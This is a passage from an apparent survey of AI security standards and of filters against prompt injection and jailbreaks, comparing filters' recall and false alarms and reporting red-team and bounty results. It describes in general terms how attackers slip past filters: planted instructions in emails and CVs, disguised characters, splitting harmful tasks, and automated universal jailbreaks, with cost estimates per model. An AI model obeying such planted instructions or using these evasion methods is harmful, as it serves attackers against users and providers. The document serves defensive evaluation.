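In the United States, NIST's documents are also voluntary. Its Generative AI Profile, from July 2024, adapts an earlier AI risk framework to generative AI. It covers 12 risks, including information security, false output and harmful bias. Its suggested actions include using filters to flag problematic inputs and outputs, and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, to check for threats such as prompt injection.

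*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) arranges its advice under the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general guide to managing security risks. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and protecting against attacks carried out with AI.

NIST built the profile on an existing framework partly in response to the people who would use it. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) reports that security chiefs were already busy and wanted help setting priorities. The security community also asked NIST to build on existing practices and identify what was new. This makes the profile easier to adopt, but it also means that the underlying framework has no separate outcome for an AI-specific safeguard such as a prompt filter.

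The draft is also provisional. The comment period closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to release a fuller public draft later in the year. NIST is separately preparing "control overlays", which adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI, including language models and agents. These should give developers more concrete instructions than the profile.

Vassilev and colleagues have updated their taxonomy of attacks in a draft dated 9 November 2026, which is open for comment until 18 December. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, which the 2025 edition barely covered. The draft supplies common terms for later standards but does not set requirements.

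### The documents compared

In the table, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A "shall" in a voluntary document applies only to those who claim to follow it.

| Document, date and force | Addressee | Input checks | Logging and investigation | Permissions | Supply chain | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223, December 2025; voluntary standard that grew out of the UK code of January 2025 | Developers, operators and data custodians | Shall check data and inputs at design and revision; names no run-time prompt filter | Shall log system and user actions; should analyse the logs | Shall grant only what the function requires | Shall release hashes and document public training data; should record source and time | Shall test before release and deployment; should use independent testers |
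| Agent guidance of the Australian Signals Directorate and partners, May 2026; voluntary | Developers, vendors and operators of agents | Should check all inputs and use prompt injection filters | Should log prompts, tool calls, memory use and retrieved information | Should grant the minimum; a human should approve high-impact actions | Should allow only approved tools and versions | Should red-team, and test whether agents can bypass safeguards |
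| IMDA's framework for agents, May 2026 version; voluntary | Organisations that deploy agents | Should set strict formats for tool inputs | Should log and monitor what agents do | Should limit each agent's tools and data | Should connect only to trusted tool servers | Should test whole tasks repeatedly |
| NIST's Generative AI Profile, July 2024; voluntary | Organisations that develop or use generative AI | Should filter problematic inputs and outputs | Should record and analyse incidents | Not a main subject | Should vet third-party components | Should red-team, including for prompt injection |
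| Cyber AI Profile by Megas and colleagues, December 2025; voluntary preliminary draft | Organisations' security programmes | No separate outcome in the underlying framework | Outcomes on log records and incident analysis | Outcome on least privilege | Outcomes on supplier risk | Outcome on improvements identified through tests |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems; law, with duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers, with some duties for deployers | Shall address manipulated inputs where appropriate | Shall record events automatically and keep logs for at least six months | No specific rule on tools; shall allow human oversight | Shall have written agreements with component suppliers | Shall test before sale or use |
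| EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models, since August 2025; law, with a voluntary code | Developers of those models | Code gives input and output filters as an example | Shall document and report serious incidents | Code limits access to model weights | Shall document the model for firms that build on it | Shall test against attacks |
| China's basic security requirements, 2024, and the national standard of November 2025; formally recommended | Providers of public generative AI services | Shall check user input with keywords, classifiers or similar methods | Binding measures require records of illegal use | Shall separate training from live systems | Shall use a registered model if it comes from a third party | Shall meet numerical targets |

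Most of the documents treat logging and testing as basic duties. Permissions get the most attention in the guidance on agents, because a chatbot without tools has few permissions to limit. The documents differ more on input checks. China requires providers to check what users type, the six agencies recommend checks on everything an agent reads, and ETSI requires checks but does not name a filter that runs during use.

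### Agreement without test results

The agreement between the documents is weaker evidence than it seems, because they draw on each other. ETSI lists related publications at the head of most of its principles, largely frameworks and guidance from bodies such as NIST, OWASP and MITRE. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list ETSI's standard and the UK code among their resources. ETSI's guide refers developers to the Singapore Cyber Security Agency's companion guide on securing AI systems. It also lists some research papers, for instance on guardrails and red-teaming. But neither the standard nor the agencies' guidance gives figures for how many attacks any recommended filter stopped, or how many harmless messages it blocked.

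Some safeguards need testing more than others. A hostile message cannot make an assistant send mail if the assistant has no tool for sending it, and a hash check will reveal a changed file. Neither claim needs an experiment to establish it. A prompt filter has to distinguish hostile sentences from harmless ones, and only tests can show whether it does so well enough to be useful. A log falls in between, since it preserves what the software writes to it, but whether that is enough to reconstruct an attack depends on the attack.

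### Can anyone check whether a system complies?

General wording lets ETSI's standard cover many kinds of AI. Its guide explains how each provision applies to a chatbot, a fraud detection system, a large model provider and a small organisation with a freely available model. Requiring a prompt filter would make no sense for a fraud detector that reads only card transactions. General wording also stays relevant for longer, which matters because new attacks appear faster than standards bodies can revise their texts. A requirement to withstand attacks will still apply when today's filters are obsolete, but companies required to install a particular type of filter might keep buying it after attackers have learned to get past it.

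A general requirement can be almost impossible to fail. One company might compare incoming messages with a short list of forbidden phrases, and another might combine several classifiers with strict limits on recipients. Both could claim to apply "checks and sanitisation", so a customer who hears that both products follow the standard learns almost nothing about which is safer. ETSI also lets operators consider cost and their own tolerance for risk when they choose controls, so a company with a high tolerance could do little.

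ETSI covers how to assess whether a system conforms to EN 304 223 in a separate specification, TS 104 216, which was still in development in January 2026, according to Wired-Gov. ETSI's guide expressly leaves this subject out. The separation is sound because it keeps the requirements general and puts the details of checking in a document that ETSI can revise more often. Checking should also be fairly easy for several provisions. An assessor can compare a hash with a file, ask for the list of permissions, or send a test message and see whether it appears in the log.

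Assessing whether a system withstands attacks is much harder. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that many methods for evaluating agents' security are still evolving, can give different results after small changes in wording, and only partly reflect real conditions. They conclude that these gaps can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Requiring a test report in a conformance specification would not solve this, because a company could choose attacks that its filter already detects.

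China's 2024 text sets a requirement that can be checked. Providers need a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. Assessors draw at least 300 from each. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second, so a provider cannot pass by blocking everything. None of the Western documents in the table sets numerical targets for both kinds of error. But the Chinese test is static, because its questions are prepared in advance, and it measures refusals of forbidden subjects, so a model could pass and still follow instructions in a stranger's email.

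An assessor who wanted similar figures for the email assistant would have to choose which attacks to try, how many times to repeat each one, and whether attackers may adjust their messages after seeing the filter's response. Someone would also have to set an acceptable attack success rate for a system that can send confidential files. EN 304 223 does not specify any of these.

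## How does an input filter decide what to block?

An input filter gives each piece of text a score and blocks the text if the score is too high. Filters differ mainly in how they compute the score. Some use a list of suspicious phrases, while others take measurements inside a language model. All of them sometimes let attacks through and sometimes block harmless messages, and adjusting a filter to reduce one kind of mistake usually increases the other.

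### One email's path through a filter

When a stranger sends the email assistant's user a message with a long attachment, the filter may first normalise the text, converting different ways of writing the same thing into one form. Attackers can disguise words with look-alike letters, invisible characters or odd spacing, and a language model can often still read the disguised words. Normalising can also remove harmless formatting that confuses a filter. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 released filters and found that one of them, PIGuard, wrongly flagged 24.6% of passages from ordinary software documentation. Removing tables, badges and links lowered this to 5.6%.

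Many filters can read only a short text at once, so the software splits a long attachment into segments, scores each one and keeps the highest score. This stops an attacker from hiding one malicious sentence in a hundred harmless pages, but it also makes false alarms more likely in long documents. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of segments, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless documents that have 20 segments.

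The software then compares the score with a threshold. Scores often run from 0 to 1, with a default threshold of 0.5. A more careful developer runs the filter on a sample of harmless text and chooses a threshold that flags very little of it. *PVDetector* (2026), which describes a filter for agents with a single purpose, uses 100 harmless queries to set a threshold that flags at most 1%. With a sample that small, a filter that flags one query in 100 could easily flag 5% in use.

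Finally, the software lets the email through, blocks it, or flags it for a person to check. Blocking might mean dropping the attachment or stopping the whole task. If the attachment was harmless, either response probably keeps the user from completing the task.

### Where a filter can stand

A filter placed between the user and the assistant is well positioned to catch jailbreaks in the user's messages, but it misses attacks hidden in a stranger's email that the assistant reads.

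A filter on retrieved documents and tool results does receive the email. The software also knows where each text came from, and telling the filter can help. One filter in Liu's tests accepts a label for the source of a text. Labelling tool results as such, instead of as "other", cut its false alarm rate from 28.6% to 10.6% in one simulated environment and from 85.6% to 4.4% in another.

A filter that checks an email often doesn't see the user's request, so it can't tell whether the user wants the assistant to follow the email's instructions. Many filters, including those tested in *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), also keep no memory between inputs, so they would miss an attempt to copy a model through thousands of queries that each look harmless.

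A filter can also check the model's answer. According to *Llama Guard 4 12B*, Meta's documentation for a filter that can check both prompts and answers, checking the prompt catches unsafe content early, while checking only the answer gives the model a chance to respond safely to an unsafe prompt. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering prevented more unsafe answers than output filtering but also caused more refusals.

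### Recall, false positives and precision

Recall is the share of malicious inputs that a filter blocks. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it blocks. Precision is the share of blocked inputs that are malicious, and it depends on how common attacks are.

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts a day, of which 1,000 are malicious, and its filter has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate:

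| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompts | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless prompts | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All prompts | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,940 prompts the filter flags, 950 are malicious, so its precision is about 9%, even though it correctly passes about 99% of harmless prompts. If one prompt in ten were malicious, its precision would be 91%. Test sets often contain about as many attacks as harmless prompts, so precision can be much higher in a test than in use.

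Lowering the false positive rate to 0.1%, with the same recall, would reduce the number of wrongly blocked prompts to 999 and raise precision to 49%. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) therefore focuses on how many attacks a filter catches at very low false positive rates. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) warns that even modest false positive rates can make a filter unusable, because most real prompts are harmless.

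False alarms add up faster in an agent because it may call several tools for one task. Liu found that a filter from the company ProtectAI flagged 30.1% of harmless tool results in AgentDojo, a simulated environment with tasks such as email and banking. These false alarms interrupted 69.1% of the tasks.

### Pattern rules and small classifiers

A pattern rule checks for particular words or phrases, often using templates that match several variants. Shire and Kim wrote rules for four kinds of warning sign, such as attempts to override instructions or extract hidden ones, and blocked a prompt if any rule matched. On a general test set, the rules blocked no harmless prompts but caught only 3.5% of attacks. On a separate set of harmless prompts, most of which discussed security, the rules blocked 22.9%. Larger collections of rules can do better, though *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports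 that they catch at most roughly 35% to 45% of subtle indirect injections. Rules are useful as a first check because they are fast and a developer can see why one blocked a message.

A trained classifier learns warning signs from examples. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters, excluding the embedding table. The larger version is about a hundredth the size of a language model with 8 billion parameters. Prompt Guard 2 takes up to 512 tokens and produces two numbers, *m* for "malicious" and *b* for "benign". The score is e^*m* / (e^*m* + e^*b*), which is above 0.5 whenever *m* is larger than *b*.

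During training, developers adjust the classifier's weights so that known attacks score higher and harmless text scores lower. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, training for the second version also penalizes extreme confidence on harmless examples, to keep the classifier from fitting them too closely. When 1% of harmless text was wrongly flagged, the first version detected 21.2% of attacks and the larger second-version model detected 97.5%. Meta credits the penalty for this increase.

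Meta measured this on its private set of jailbreaks. Liu found that, at the same false positive rate, the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4% of injections in AgentDojo's tool results and 57.9% in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. On BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, tables and code, it caught only 10.4%.

Part of the reason may be that Meta designed Prompt Guard 2 to flag explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. Meta dropped a wider category, for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, because it was too broad to be useful. A stranger who politely asks for a contract by email need not mention any earlier instructions, so the email could fall outside what the filter is designed to flag.

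### Language models as judges

A larger language model can apply a written policy. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to do this. Its input contains a list of forbidden categories with descriptions, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's or the assistant's part. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the violated categories. The filter's score comes from the probability of the first word of this output.

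A developer can change Llama Guard's policy by editing the text, without training a new model. Inan and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's moderation examples, using a measure that combines precision and recall over all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect filter. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's and 0.872 with descriptions and a few examples added. It scored 0.945 on its own test set but 0.626 on ToxicChat, which comes from a different source and contains real users' conversations with a chatbot.

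Like Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, Llama Guard is mainly a filter for jailbreaks and misuse, because its categories cover harmful subjects such as violence and crime. It is less suited to prompt injection. Shire and Kim found that a small version, Llama Guard 3-1B, caught 42% of their prompt injections.

Developers can change the question a judge answers. Liu gave two general language models the user's request and a tool result, and asked whether the result was meant to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. At a 1% false positive rate, they caught 54% to 78% of injections in the two simulated environments. But one model caught only 1% of BIPIA's attacks that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. Liu had asked about unwanted actions, and did not test whether a broader question would have helped. A judge is itself a language model that reads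 hostile text, so Meta warns that prompt injection may work on Llama Guard.

### Planted instructions and internal activations

DataSentinel detects injections by checking whether a text distracts a model from the filter's own instruction. The filter tells a separate language model to repeat a secret random string and ignore the text that follows, then adds the email. If the string is missing from the answer, the model has probably followed an instruction in the email instead, so the filter blocks the email.

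The secret-string test works best with a model that is easy to distract. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains its detection model to be more vulnerable to injection. For a given text, let *L* be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model repeats the secret string, so that *L* is high when repetition is unlikely. Training raises *L* for texts with injected instructions and lowers it for clean ones. Between rounds of training, a simulated attacker searches for wording that keeps *L* low and makes the assistant's own model carry out the injected task. The detection model then trains on these harder examples. This is a minimax game, in which one side minimises a quantity that the other maximises.

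The method missed at most 7% of existing attacks on seven tasks with short texts, such as spam detection and summarising. It is weaker when the attacker wants a different answer to the same task. In one adaptive test, where the real and injected tasks were both to judge a text's sentiment, it missed 87% of attacks. The job candidate who hides a request for approval in a CV is attempting a similar attack.

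*PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a suspicious text to a language model and examines the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it reads. The filter takes the activations that one middle layer produces for the last token, which contain information about the whole text. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability that the text contains added instructions. The researchers trained these weights on 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 with added instructions, then chose the layer that best separated the two groups. No layer worked well in a model without instruction training, which suggests that the signal comes from learning to follow instructions.

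Zou and colleagues also ran other filters on the same texts. DataSentinel flagged every clean document in both of their sets of long texts, while PIShield flagged 2% in one set and none in the other. DataSentinel was trained on short texts, so a long document alone may make its easily diverted model fail to repeat the string.

PIShield has a different weakness. It detects whether a text contains an instruction, so it may flag legitimate ones, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge. This matters a great deal for an email assistant because ordinary work emails are full of requests. Their clean test data was mostly passages for answering questions, so the false positive rate in a real mailbox could be much higher than the 0.5% they report.

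Developers can run several filters in stages. tianpan.co's *Prompt Injection Detection at 100,000 Requests Per Day*, a practitioner's blog post, suggests running quick checks first and saving language-model judges for a sample of traffic or for high-stakes decisions. It estimates that pattern rules take 1 to 5 milliseconds and a judge takes 100 to 500. The results in the table come from different tests and hardware, so they cannot be used to rank the filters.

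| Filter | Size | Delay per check | Result reported by its developers | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules of Shire and Kim | Four groups of patterns | 1–5 ms for rules in general (tianpan.co) | 3.5% recall, no false positives | 3,918 prompts, about half of them attacks |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 22 or 86 million parameters | 19 or 92 ms | 88.7% or 97.5% recall at a 1% false positive rate | Meta's private set of English jailbreaks |
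| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion parameters | 100–500 ms for judges in general (tianpan.co) | 69% recall, 11% false positive rate | Meta's in-house set of English model answers |
| DataSentinel | 7 billion parameters; a 1-billion version also works | 1.6 s; 0.7 s for the small version | At least 93% recall, false positive rate of 0–1% | Seven short-text tasks |
| PIShield | A linear classifier on a model with 8 billion parameters | 33 ms | 98.6% recall, 0.5% false positive rate | Average over eight sets of attacks and six of clean text |

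### What happens when an attacker tries again

A filter with 95% recall misses 5% of attacks. If an attacker made fifty tries, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance of all fifty failing would be 0.95^50, or about 8%. The chance of at least one passing would be about 92%.

Repeated attempts to get past a filter are not independent. A trained classifier normally gives the same text the same score each time, so resending a blocked email won't get it through, and a slightly reworded one may well get a similar score. Scores also tend to be extreme. When Shire and Kim ran their best detector on harmless prompts that resembled attacks, 63% scored 0.1 or less and 32% scored 0.9 or more. That left few borderline prompts that a small change might move across the threshold.

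A filter that misses only 5% of attacks can therefore still miss nearly every attack of a particular kind. Suppose 5% of attackers use a kind of message that always passes and the rest use kinds that never do. After fifty tries each, still only 5% of attackers would have succeeded. Liu found that every filter except PIGuard missed most instructions to perform an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard, whose training data included examples from the same benchmark, caught 93% of them. The next best filter caught 39%, and no other caught more than 20%.

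An attacker who learns from each blocked message can do better than the simple calculation predicts, and one whose account the provider suspends after three attempts will do worse. Even if a message gets past the filter, the model may still ignore the instruction.

### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Classifiers can learn to flag certain words even when the prompt's intent is harmless. *InjecGuard* (2024) calls this "over-defense" and shows that two well-known filters flagged a harmless sentence because it contained the word "ignore". Its test set, NotInject, consists of harmless prompts with one, two or three such trigger words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) used NotInject to compare newer filters. Granite's false positive rate rose from 1.77% with one trigger word to 10.62% with three, while LLaDA-Guard had no false positives. In Mozilla.ai's measurements, published on its page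 *prompt guard*, Prompt Guard 2 wrongly flagged 3.2% of NotInject prompts.

Shire and Kim used more natural examples. They selected 872 harmless prompts about subjects such as security or instructions for AI systems from public collections, and wrote another 600 themselves. Their best detector almost perfectly separated attacks from harmless prompts on the general test set, where it blocked only 1.2% of the harmless ones, but it blocked 31% of the prompts from public collections.

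Shire and Kim tried every threshold for three types of detector and found none that kept strong overall performance while blocking fewer than 10% of these harmless prompts. Training on extra harmless examples almost eliminated false alarms on the prompts Shire and Kim had written, but left many on the public ones. A developer who tests a filter only on examples like those used to retrain it could easily miss the remaining false alarms.

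The researchers deliberately chose difficult prompts, so these figures don't predict how often a filter will block ordinary users. The figures matter most for people whose normal work resembles an attack. For example, an assistant might refuse to open the emails that a company's security team needs to discuss.

### Filters tuned to a particular domain

Singapore's framework calls for developers to tailor filters to the risks of a domain, and there is good evidence that a general filter can fail in a particular one. Shire and Kim tested a small classifier on four specialised subjects and found problems in two of them that an average over all four would have hidden. The classifier wrongly blocked about 0.2% of harmless medical texts but 25% of legal ones, although the legal figure varied widely between training runs. It caught over 99% of attacks in medical, legal and financial language, but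 only 44% of those phrased in terms of computer code.

Meta says fine-tuning Prompt Guard on an application's own prompts improves accuracy and reduces false positives. *CAPTURE* (2025) describes one way to do this, training separate classifiers for Python programming, films and shares by adding attacks and harmless prompts from each subject to general training data. The harmless prompts included trigger words so that the classifiers would learn that these words can be innocent in context.

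The format of the training examples can matter as much as their subject. PIGuard was trained on complete emails, tables and code from BIPIA. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 95.1% of that benchmark's injections, even though Liu used only attack texts that were absent from its training data. It caught 2.1% of the injections in AgentDojo's tool results. Its training data also included many of the attack texts that Liu placed in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. It caught 52.1% of those texts and 55.8% of the τ-bench texts that were not in its training data, so training on an attack text gave no advantage when the text appeared in a new format.

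Horizon-Labs' filter performed best in both simulated environments, catching 82.2% of injections in AgentDojo and all of them in τ-bench. It had been trained on documents and tool results with planted instructions, and Liu found none of the benchmarks' attack texts in the parts of its training data that he searched. A hospital that wants to tailor a filter should therefore train and test it on records in the form its assistant will receive, since medical vocabulary alone may not be enough.

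## Do filters stop people from misusing a model?

Filters stop most attempts to misuse the best-defended models and make the rest slow and expensive. They don't stop a determined expert, and they don't hinder someone who can run the model without them. The attacker here is the user, like the employee who wants a fraudulent letter from a bank. Most published tests involve more dangerous requests, for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, because developers have worked hardest to block those.

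### How Anthropic builds its filters

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tailors a filter to a subject by writing rules in plain language. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this list of rules a constitution. The constitution lists harmful topics, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and related harmless ones, such as high-school chemistry. The harmless topics help keep the filter from learning to block chemistry in general.

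A language model without safety training then writes prompts on these topics, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and paraphrases the examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, while another model generates new attacks. The researchers add harmless prompts from contractors and train two classifiers on the full set. When a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

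The input classifier reads the prompt before Claude answers, and the output classifier reads only the answer. After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the software cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. Because one high estimate is enough to end an answer, the researchers gradually shift during training from judging each token's estimate separately to judging the highest estimate so far.

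### The tests of 2025

Anthropic tests mainly for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that reliably get detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions on a subject. Sharma and colleagues argue that an amateur needs help with many steps and can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is of limited use.

Anthropic first tested a prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It invited 405 people to get the protected model to answer ten questions about weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The 183 who took an active part spent about 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives, though nine contained more than six such answers. At full detail, the most successful participant got answers to six questions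 across all of that participant's reports.

One report appeared to show a complete success, but the researchers then found a software error that had let through up to 128 tokens after the filter flagged an answer. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was unusable as a product.

The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had made a universal jailbreak the goal. In his view, a method that gets answers to only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues respond to this kind of concern with a simple model, in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step of a long process. The chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a ten-step process would then be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, but some test questions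 were far easier to get answered than others. Willison's measure is the right one for an attacker who already knows most of the process and might need help with only one step.

Anthropic then built a more practical version from smaller models, with rules about chemical weapons only. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's announcement of the method, reports a test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They increased the computation needed for an answer by 23.7%. Filters made with the same method to cover a wider range of weapons wrongly refused more requests, about 1.74% of traffic.

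The input filter seems to stop most of the attacks that get past Claude's ordinary safety training. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the prompts from the prototype's test against several versions of the system. With safety training alone, about 14% of attacks succeeded. Adding an input filter cut this to 2%, and adding an output filter as well cut it to 0.5%.

All of these replays used fixed prompts. In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Almost 14,000 people tried. Anthropic mainly analyzed the 339 who got past at least one question and spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline.

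People who could watch the system's responses and adjust got past it within a week, although it had stopped more than 95% of prepared attacks. Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker might have to find out in a laboratory. The company also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

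### What the 2026 version changed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing uncovered two classes of attack that got past the older filters. These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. The researchers were not reassured, because the gap between the two lower scores suggests that someone could find an attack that does less damage to the answers.

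The researchers' main remedy was a single filter that read the prompt and the answer together, because some answers look harmless without the question. This "exchange classifier" checks the prompt first, then keeps checking the answer against it as the answer grows. It needed about 50% more computing than the older pair of filters, so they looked for ways to reduce this.

They did this by adding a lightweight filter that reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. A false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the first filter can raise many of them. About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The two-stage design, newer models and more efficient software together cut the computing power needed to less than a fifth of what it had been.

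The final version uses Claude's own activations for the first stage. These are the numbers that the model computes anyway as it reads and writes, and PIShield uses them in a similar way to detect prompt injection. At each token *t*, a small calculation called a linear probe produces a score:

*z*ₜ = *w* · *a*ₜ + *b*

Here *a*ₜ is the list of activations from all the model's layers, and *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate filter with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

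Each training example has a single label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to give harmless openings uncertain scores. The researchers therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and weight the error at each position in proportion to e raised to the averaged score. Passages that already score high then count most, and harmless openings hardly count. The averaging also prevents a single odd word from setting off an alarm.

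When the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the exchange too, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone.

Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 to measure how often it would refuse queries. It flagged 0.05% of them. Testers then spent about 1,736 hours attacking the system. The table compares the four designs. A "serious weakness" is an attack method that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

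| Design | Computing cost (older filters = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of input and output filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads prompt and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter followed by an accurate one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by a probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

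The new system's clearest gain is that it uses less computing. If the older filters in this comparison added about as much to Claude's computing as the 2025 version did, the new system adds less than 1%. The improvement in refusals depends on which version of the older filters is used for comparison. The paper emphasises the fall from 0.38%, but its rebuilt version of the older filters refused only 0.073%, and the new system refuses about a third less than that.

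The gain in security is less certain, because the testers found so few weaknesses. At the older filters' rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal between three and four weaknesses on average. Even if the new system were no stronger, there would be a 12% chance of finding one or none. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between some rounds, so the comparison isn't exact.

Nobody in the final round found a method that got the model to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model. Nobody in the paid programme had found one for the previous design either, but experts outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. A universal jailbreak may therefore exist even if a bounty programme doesn't find one.

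### What independent testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, attacks companies' safeguards to help improve them. By December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But the effort required had risen sharply. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known method for getting one leading system to answer questions about biological misuse. Doing the same with another, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new method. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

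This roughly fortyfold increase applies to two systems and to one of the most heavily defended subjects. Differences between subjects can be similarly large within one model. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research non-profit FAR.AI, reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other kinds of harm. The employee who wants a fraudulent letter would probably need about 10 minutes.

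More capable models aren't necessarily better protected. AISI compared models' scores on difficult science questions with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, and found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Its testers attribute the differences mainly to how much effort a company puts into its defences. A more capable model may sometimes be easier to attack, because it can understand a language or code that a weaker filter can't.

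Hours of expert work are also an imperfect measure of security because attackers can automate the work. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a technique exists, the difficulty of an attack depends more on computing power and on how many failed attempts a provider will tolerate than on skill.

FAR.AI measures the cost in dollars instead. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it built a toolkit that combines known jailbreak techniques automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The results, published in July 2026, estimate what an attacker would spend to find one:

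| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for all subjects; $24 for cyberattacks alone |

These estimates assume an attacker who makes little effort and relies on the toolkit. For some models, an expert who learned from earlier attempts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The test also covers whole products, including the models' own safety training, so it doesn't isolate what the filters contribute. But it shows that strong protection was commercially possible by mid-2026 and that some leading companies had not achieved it. FAR.AI says defences already exist for every weakness it found and that other developers use them.

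### Why Anthropic paused new releases

Anthropic has since decided that its filters are not good enough for its next models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company recently paused the general release of new frontier models (the most capable ones) until it can improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the passage in which he says the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

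The essay also announces a delay of at least six weeks in training a new model. Some news coverage confused this with the pause in releases, but only the pause depends on the misuse filters. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the training delay is meant to give the company time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, or how well it follows people's intentions and values. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

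Amodei's statement is important evidence because it comes from the company with some of the strongest published results, and because delaying a product costs money. A more capable model can give more dangerous help, so a miss rate that was acceptable for Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be unacceptable for its successors, even if the filters have not become worse.

The passage gives no figures and doesn't specify how the filters fell short. They might miss too many attacks, block too much legitimate work or cover too few subjects. Each problem would need a different fix. Outsiders can't judge how close Anthropic is to meeting its standard until it publishes that standard.

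### Harmless parts and legitimate work

A filter can only assess the text it receives. If someone splits a harmful task into questions that each have an ordinary purpose, there may be no harmful exchange to detect. Participants in Anthropic's first test tried this, among many other approaches. A stricter filter would mainly affect the students and engineers who ask the same questions for ordinary reasons. A provider that examines an account's whole history has a better chance of noticing a pattern, but it sees only the questions sent to its own service.

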